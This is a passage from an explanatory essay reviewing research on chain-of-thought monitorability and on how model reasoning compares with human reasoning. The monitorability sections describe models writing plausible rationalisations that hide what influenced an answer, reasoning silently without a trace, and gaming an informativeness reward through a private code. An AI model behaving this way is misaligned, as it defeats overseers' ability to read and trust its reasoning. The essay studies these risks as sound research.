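They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using GRPO on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following (such as keeping to a required format), or on mixtures of these. A third model used the traces to classify whether a hint had changed each answer. Their main score is the share of affected traces that this model identified correctly, multiplied by the share of unaffected traces that it identified correctly. If it identified 80% of the affected traces and 75%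 of the unaffected ones, the score would be 0.6.

Averaged over the two models, this score rose within the first 300 training steps by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.15 with the full mixture, 0.11 with maths or code, and 0.06 with science. The next 500 steps added at most 0.09 with any dataset, and the score fell slightly with maths. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they compare the starting model with the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

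Other details of the training also affected the score. For the smaller model, the average was 0.21 after training on hard maths problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Allowing attempts of up to 8,192 tokens during training gave 0.29, compared with 0.36 for a limit of 4,096. Better performance on the tasks didn't reliably go with a better score.

This looks like the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but the two studies differ in almost everything except the kind of reward.

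| | Yu and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Followed instructions, but not yet trained to write long traces | Already trained on long traces |
| Practice | 40 kinds of puzzle | Maths, code, science and instruction-following |
| Main test | Cut the trace, or see whether a reader can work from it | Add a hint and see whether the trace reveals its effect |
| Effect of RLVR | CIR fell on 19 kinds of puzzle and SR on 17 | The score usually rose early, then levelled off |

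The tests can give conflicting results for the same trace. Suppose a model writes, "An expert thinks the answer is B, and I have no better idea, so B." The trace does well on the hint test because it reveals the hint's influence. But the model might have answered B without the trace, in which case cutting it doesn't change the answer and CIR is near zero.

Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the models came to rely more on their traces. They found that the score was usually higher when a model's responses were less varied, which fits with sharpening the model's existing habits into something easier to read. The score was also higher when the model attended more to the question while writing, and lower when it attended more to the trace while writing the answer. They warn that a high score could give a false sense of security, because a model might follow the question closely and write a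 plausible rationalisation.

Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, so they also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on the hint test mostly did well on this one too, but the pattern was much less consistent for the smaller model.

The studies' results may differ partly because they started with different models. Xiong and colleagues used models that had already been trained to imitate long traces, and Yu and colleagues found that just 64 example traces changed the effect of RLVR on their own measures. Nobody has checked this explanation by running both kinds of starting model through both sets of tests.

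OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, which suggests that RLVR did little harm at the scale then in use. It also reports that longer traces were easier to monitor. This is compatible with the poor result for longer attempts in training, because a model can write more on a given question without having been trained with a looser length limit.

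### Dots and invalid traces

Some experiments suggest that a model can benefit from writing a trace even when the trace's meaning is irrelevant. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper by researchers at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

Dots can help because the network does a full pass of computation for every token, so a row of dots lets it do more work on different parts of a problem in parallel. But every dot is the same, so writing one can't carry a partial result from the upper layers back to the lower ones, as writing "−2" in the row of running totals can. Dots should therefore be a poor replacement for a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. The experiment shows that a trace can help without meaning anything, but not that ordinary traces help in that way.

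In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones didn't make it worse at a formal reasoning task, according to Quanta Magazine. A model the group trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution.

Kambhampati compares reasoning traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. The model might instead have used the wrong traces as extra room for computation, like the dots, or learned to go directly from problem to solution and ignored the trace. Removing the trace would help distinguish these explanations, since only a model that ignores its trace should do just as well without one.

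These results are some evidence against the idea that imitation ensures a model's written steps produce its answer. The models learned from example traces, and imitation raises the probability of each token in a trace whether or not the answer depends on that token. A model can therefore learn to write steps that look valid and separately learn to produce the right answer.

Natural traces also often contain a lot of text that has little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to benchmark maths questions. The other 40% to 70% had a larger effect, so much of the written reasoning did help produce the answers. A step can also be sensible without changing the answer, such as checking a sum that turns out to be right. Several researchers told the magazine that negative results from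 small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

### Reasoning without a trace

More pretraining on human text may weaken the link between a model's written steps and its answer, so outcome rewards may not be the main threat to it. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing anything down.

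A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, or 3 bits per token. Pretraining aims only to lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

Better prediction would plausibly produce hidden reasoning, because people leave out much of their working. If a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no steps, a model has to predict 408 without writing any. The list of factored numbers in Yudkowsky's argument is a harder example. Imitation teaches a model to write out the steps that people wrote, but rewards it for doing the work inside the network when they left the steps out.

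draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without a trace. The post calls on all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. A correlation of this kind doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, since models that predict better are often larger too, with more layers to reason in. For the question of whether pretraining keeps reasoning visible, that hardly matters. Developers enlarge models largely in order to predict text better, and the hidden reasoning comes along with it either way.

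Architecture can add to the effect. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that OpenAI denies this design caused Astra's drop in monitorability.

A model that can solve a problem without a trace may still use the trace when it writes one. Pachocki and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability. They also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a different proxy, a model's control over what its trace contains. They expect both kinds of change to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their traces.

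Models seem to depend less on their written steps when a problem is easy for them. Du and colleagues found fewer pivotal steps on easy problems, and Yu and colleagues found traces that did not contribute to the answer on puzzles that a model could learn without reasoning. As models improve, more problems become easy for them. A model may need its trace to solve a competition problem, while its successor may write much the same trace without needing it.

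The UK's AI Security Institute has been tracking the properties that make models monitorable in its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training for informative traces

Developers can also train models directly to maintain the link between trace and answer. An early method was the prover-verifier game, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used in 2024 to make models' solutions easier to check. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and another, the verifier, judges them. Yu and colleagues drew on this work for their SR measure.

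*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tries three methods for training models to describe how a change to the question, such as an added hint, affected them. In two, a model learns from a version of itself that receives extra guidance. The third uses reinforcement learning with other language models as judges. All three generally improved measured monitorability, by amounts that varied between models. But this kind of training targets influences that the researchers chose in advance.

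In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for being informative about the model's own output, so that nobody has to decide beforehand what a reader should look for. They aim to increase mutual information, which here means the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals.

To estimate it, they sample a group of attempts at each question, as GRPO does, and calculate how probable each output would be after every trace in the group:

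reward = (1 / length of output) × log [p(output after its own trace) / average p(output after each trace in the group)]

Suppose there are four attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average probability is 0.35. The reward is the logarithm of 0.8/0.35, about 0.83, divided by the output's length. If the output were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because its own trace wouldn't help a reader predict it.

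When a model would produce the same output whatever it wrote beforehand, every trace earns zero reward, including a clear and correct one. Training then has no basis for favouring one trace over another, so the method can do little for problems that the model no longer needs to reason about in writing.

A model could also earn the reward with a private code. If it began every trace leading to answer A with "apple" and every trace leading to B with "brick", its traces would be very informative about the answer but useless to a person. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing the output it produces from a given trace, but not for writing different traces. They also concentrate the training on the least informative traces, so that the model can't raise its average by improving the ones that are already good.

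In one test, they first used an ordinary kind of reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter traces. Another model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. After 200 training steps, the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new objective recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction.

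These traces were never bad, so the recovery on GPQA-Diamond was less than 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Anwar and colleagues also used the resampling test from Du and colleagues, which doesn't depend on a judge's impression. After the training that shortened the traces, 37.4% of traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer. The new objective raised this to 41.9%, and such steps also made up a larger share of the text. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, but the direction was the same at the other thresholds they tried.

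A person would have considerably more to read for each pivotal step, and this drawback is clearer when the method starts from a model whose traces had not been shortened. With the looser of two limits on how far the model could change, the average trace on GPQA-Diamond grew from 71 sentences to 115. The share of traces with a pivotal step rose only from 41.9% to 45.5%, and the ranges again overlapped. On a set of everyday ethical questions, a smaller model's traces roughly doubled in length and pivotal steps became sparser.

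The method can change a model's behaviour as well as its trace. In tests on a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the traces became better predictors of whether a response would be unsafe. The share of unsafe responses also fell on two of the three benchmarks, from 25.7% to 19.0% on one and from 31.1% to 22.4% on the other. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between "revelation", where the model behaves as before and its trace shows more, and "replacement", where it switches to different reasoning and different behaviour. Their objective does not favour either, so a developer who only wanted to see a model's existing reasoning more clearly may end up with a model that reasons differently.

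## How model reasoning compares with human reasoning

Cutting a trace short can show whether a model needs it. To find out whether a person would have reasoned the same way, researchers have to measure some aspect of how people do a task and compare the results with a model's. If imitation gives models human-like reasoning and optimisation for solved problems takes it away, models should become more like people as they get better at predicting text, and less like people after RLVR.

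Researchers could check the effect of RLVR directly by testing the same model just before and just after it, but they have mostly compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The two usually differ in size, training data and how much they write before answering, and any of these differences could make one look more human.

### How readers and models predict the next word

People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a language model gave it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers record how long people look at each word and check how much surprisal helps predict those times.

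Early studies found that models which predicted text better also predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports that this trend reverses for larger models. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied both model size and the amount of training data. Most of the models fitted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, and their predictions then diverged from human expectations as training continued. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains about 3,000 times as many tokens.

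Oh attributes this effect mainly to the amount of training data. This is plausible because a model trained on trillions of tokens may easily predict a minor politician's surname from the first name, which most readers would find harder.

The pattern isn't universal. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tested models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on three sets of Chinese reading times. The numbers below show how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time people spent on a word. They can be compared within a row but not between rows.

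| Reading data | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On GECO, the largest model fitted readers best. On the other two, the fit got worse beyond a fairly small size.

*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) fine-tuned language models to match human reading times. Models that matched those times more closely tended to be worse at predicting text.

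This evidence counts against the idea that more imitation always makes a model more human-like, although none of it involves RLVR and reading speed is very different from reasoning. It also fits Yudkowsky's point that predicting what people write is a different task from being a person. A model trained to predict text can become more like a human reader for a while, then surpass every reader at prediction.

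### Arguments with believable conclusions

The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that mice are flowers, since mice need water too. People often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, and often reject valid ones whose conclusions are false. Psychologists call this a content effect, or belief bias.

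*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) credits Lampinen and colleagues (2024) with first showing that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the content fits what they know about the world. Models could have picked up this human habit by imitation, or they could have learned that true sentences are common in text, which then influenced their judgements.

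Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 arguments adapted from psychology experiments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, but the gap nearly disappeared in the most accurate models. The researchers didn't test people on the same arguments.

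The models tested include two 80-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Next that look like an ideal pair for comparison. The ordinary "Instruct" version did 7.9 points worse where logic and belief agree than where they conflict, while the "Thinking" version did 28 points better. Training the model to reason seems to have made it much more prone to a human bias.

However, the set of arguments is unbalanced. Of the 160 conclusions, 122 are labelled unbelievable, many because they contain made-up words such as "blargs". Given the published counts, a model that rejected every argument without reading it would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree but only 20 of the 78 where they conflict, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points.

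The Thinking version rejected most arguments and accepted only 43% of the valid ones. This reluctance would produce a gap of about 30 points even if belief had no effect. The Instruct version accepted arguments much more readily, which would produce a gap of about −9.5 points. So the two versions differ almost entirely in how readily they accept an argument.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a fairer measure. They built 1,280 arguments, measured the effect of belief separately for valid and invalid ones, and averaged the two so that a general tendency to accept or reject arguments cancels out. When it answered immediately, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. It rejected 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5%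 of those with true ones. The average effect is about 35 percentage points.

When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, the bias fell to about 10 points. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to write long traces, the bias fell from 21 points to 1. Writing the steps removed most of the bias without any change in training. Comparing a reasoning model that writes at length with an ordinary model that answers at once therefore mixes the effect of RLVR with that of writing.

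A model can lose the bias without becoming less human-like. A person who stops to check an argument may also become less biased, so a model that writes out its steps might just resemble a more careful person.

### Mistakes that follow the frequency of text

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. For a person with a pencil and a printed alphabet, a shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13. But a shift of 13 is much more common on the internet, and early language models were much better at it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted such mistakes from the fact that models are trained to predict text. They also found that models did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

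McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. They found that o1 was much less sensitive to how common a task was. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. Some of the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks returned when they made the tasks harder. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

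The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect on o1's accuracy. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 47% when the decoded message was very unlikely text to 92% when it was very likely. This suggests that optimising for solved problems reduced the effects of imitating human text but didn't remove them. However, McCoy and colleagues compared o1 with five other models, not with an earlier stage of itself. The o1 preview they tested is also more than two years old, and the tasks may be too easy for likelihood to affect current models' accuracy.

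Whether these mistakes differ from a person's is less clear. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly but kept doubting its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". A person breaking a code would reasonably have the same doubt. People also remember a sentence more easily than the same words in random order, so they might make more mistakes when reversing an unlikely list. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people on their ciphers. A model that finds a shift of 12 much harder than a shift of 13 is probably unlike a person who knows the method, but judging the other effects would require testing people on the same problems.

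### Thinking time and the length of the trace

A 2025 study in the journal PNAS did measure people. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems, then compared how long people took with how many tokens the models wrote before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. This was true within each of seven types of problem and also between types. Arithmetic was the least demanding type for both, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids were the most demanding. (The preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reports the same pattern for four types.)

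*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how closely the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated with human response time. Within a type of problem, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times. Between types, it was a striking 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven averages.

Fedorenko points out that developers want correct answers and don't care whether models reach them as people do. If optimisation took human-like reasoning away, R1 should have been a poor match for people, but it wasn't. The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced the match, though, because the models might have matched people before that training.

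Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared 14 models on six of the seven types of problem, with response times from between 24 and 310 people for each. (The first Chinese idiom in the title is about someone who tries to copy the way people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets their own way of walking.)

| Models | Training after pretraining | Average correlation with human response time |
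|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and a lot of RLVR | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mainly instruction-following and human preferences | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary Qwen and Llama models | Instruction-following | 0.53 |
| Six Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1 | SFT on R1's output | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that human-like reasoning comes from reinforcement learning and not from passive imitation. This conclusion is nearly the reverse of the popular argument, and it is stronger than their results support. The ordinary models already had a correlation of 0.53, so most of the match doesn't depend on heavy RLVR.

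R1 and V3 are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. They differ by only 0.08. However, V3 also had other training after pretraining, so it isn't the model from which R1's reinforcement learning began.

The drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is better evidence, because the two groups of models have the same sizes and come from the same families. But it is evidence about imitating a reasoning model's traces, not about imitating people. Hu and colleagues also used ordinary instruction-trained models for comparison instead of raw base models, so the comparison isn't strictly between the same models before and after training on the traces.

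Their explanation for the drop doesn't work. They found that the distilled models used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary ones, and suggest that the distilled models mechanically lengthen their answers by a fixed factor. But multiplying every trace length by the same number can't change a correlation. The distilled models must also have distributed their tokens differently across problems, which a fixed multiplier doesn't explain.

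### Why the same costs can come from different methods

Trace length might track response time because harder problems contain more items. In the list problem, a person who keeps a running total takes 7 steps for a list of 7 numbers, 14 for a list of 14 and 28 for a list of 28. A program that adds up every possible stretch needs 28, 105 and 406 sums. On the logarithmic scale that Hu and colleagues used, these two sets of counts have a correlation of more than 0.99, even though the strategies are quite different.

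The psychologist Dujmović made a similar objection to de Varda's study by comparing a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but the bird flaps its wings and the car burns petrol. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that people's and models' effort varies similarly with the demands of a problem, not that they follow the same steps. That position is sensible, but it makes the result weak evidence about whether people and models use the same strategies.

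More detailed comparisons can rule out some trivial explanations for similarities between people and models, such as problem length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems about finding the best explanation for something. People took longer on longer problems (a correlation of 0.67), so the study removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Human response time was still clearly related to the number of tokens GPT-OSS-120B used.

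The sums 23 + 45 and 27 + 45 are equally long, but only the second requires carrying a 1. Hu and Wang report that people were reliably slower on sums with carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. For sums in digits, GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more when carrying was required. A model that adds in columns, as school textbooks teach, might need the extra tokens for the same reason a person needs the extra time. A general tendency to write more about longer problems wouldn't explain the difference.

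Hu and Wang also varied a setting that controls how much effort GPT-OSS puts into reasoning. The match with people barely changed, so they infer that it was set during training. But on arithmetic, the setting hardly changed the length of the traces, so little change in the match would be expected there. Because they tested only the finished models, they can't say which stage of training was responsible.

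The match should be weaker where the difficulty comes from how people read or remember things. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested this with made-up words. People's responses depend a lot on the letters and fragments in such a word, while a language model receives tokens that may not match them. Across 50 items, o4-mini wrote more on those that took people longer, but the study found no general correspondence between token counts and human effort.

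A more surprising case involves sentences that mislead the reader, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion". Most people first take "the memo" to be what the secretary typed, and have to start again at "neared". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave R1 questions about 114 such sentences, each paired with a simpler version. R1 wrote slightly longer traces for the misleading ones on average. The structure of English explains some of the difficulty, because anyone reading from left to right might make the wrong guess. R1 may also have learned from text that these sentences are known to be confusing. The paper didn't test the model before its reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether RLVR strengthened or weakened the effect.

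Similar mistakes can also have different causes. The most influential explanation for belief bias in people is that a fast, intuitive system competes with a slower, analytical one. Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction in their models' internal activity that represents "valid" and another that represents "true". The two were fairly similar, and adding the "true" direction could flip a model's judgement about whether an argument was valid. This may be the network's version of human intuition, or it may have nothing to do with it, and we can't tell which from the matching mistakes.

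### People thinking aloud

Response times and mistakes are indirect evidence, so it would be better to compare the reasoning itself. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,346 recordings of people who were asked to talk while they solved problems. The recordings covered 30 problems, from simple story problems to open-ended cases. The study also collected one trace per problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 then labelled 28 features in every transcript and trace, such as checking a step, working backwards or commenting on one's own ability.

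Every feature in the human transcripts also appeared in the models' traces. Adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 features were more common in the models, and step-by-step organisation was 67% more common. People more often mentioned their circumstances and their own limits. In one problem, about a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts, people and models reached the same diagnosis, but the person in the published example reasoned from their own feelings, while the model analysed the situation from outside.

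Some of these differences probably arise because the models answered correctly more often. We estimate from the published averages that about 38% of the human transcripts led to a correct answer, compared with nearly 80% of the models' traces. Among those that did, the gap in step-by-step organisation shrinks from 67% to 26%, and comments about one's own knowledge or ability are slightly more common in the models' traces.

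People's reasoning was much less coherent when they went wrong, and they sometimes said that they were bad at this type of problem. The models' traces stayed almost as coherent when the answer was wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that language models write consistent-sounding text by default, so a failed attempt is harder to spot by reading it.

On open-ended problems, the models kept track of their goals considerably less than on well-defined problems and checked their work much less often. People kept track of their goals a little more and checked their work about as often. Li and colleagues think the models may have learned to check themselves from rewards for verifiable answers, and so do it less when a problem has no verifiable answer.

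RLVR could plausibly have this effect on human-likeness, but Li and colleagues didn't test any model before and after RLVR. At least six of the 15 are models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 through SFT, and they could have learned the habit from R1. The habit could also come from pretraining, since the people who wrote that text might check their sums in writing more often than their opinions.

Thinking aloud is also an imperfect standard for human reasoning. People don't say the steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them. Someone who needs 7 × 8 just says "56", while a model may write out the whole multiplication. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why most features are more common in the models' traces. Talking can be slower than thinking, and people who know that someone will listen may tidy up what they say or leave out an embarrassing guess.

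The choice of human text also matters, since people mostly publish finished explanations. A trace that looks like a textbook solution would seem human next to a textbook but odd next to a recording of someone working through a problem aloud. A difference between traces and recordings could therefore come from comparing writing with speech, since any person's writing and speech would also differ.

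Li and colleagues then tested whether the models could use a suggested order of steps that was better than their usual one. In successful traces, the model usually identified the important features of a problem first, whereas in typical traces it started working towards a solution straight away. Instructions describing the successful order raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 9.7 points on open-ended problems. This fits the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that models can take useful steps but don't always take them at the right time.

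The largest gain was 18.8 points on dilemmas, which have no clearly right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and the reference answers, and another model graded the responses against those answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models learning to answer more like Claude.

### What changes after pretraining

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reach a conclusion much closer to the popular argument. Post-training usually means everything developers do after pretraining, including SFT, training on human preferences and RLVR. Any of these could make a model less human-like, so the conclusion isn't specific to RLVR.

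Some of the change happened before reasoning models existed. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that these biases then disappeared in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two years before o1. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT to give answers that people liked, and people generally dislike answers with mistakes, including mistakes that people commonly make.

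Researchers could run a fairer test using Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They could give each version the same arithmetic, arguments and misleading sentences, and compare them all with the same people. They would need to let every version write equally long traces, or at least measure how much the length matters. They could also train two copies from the same starting point, one by SFT on human solutions and the other by RLVR, and see which became more like people.

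Reinforcement learning can bring a model's output closer to human behaviour when the reward depends on matching that behaviour. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes models trained to predict how people choose between risky options. In one method, reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward for predicting people's choices well. It was about as accurate as a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same human data. However, a model can correctly predict which gamble a person will take without sharing that person's preference.
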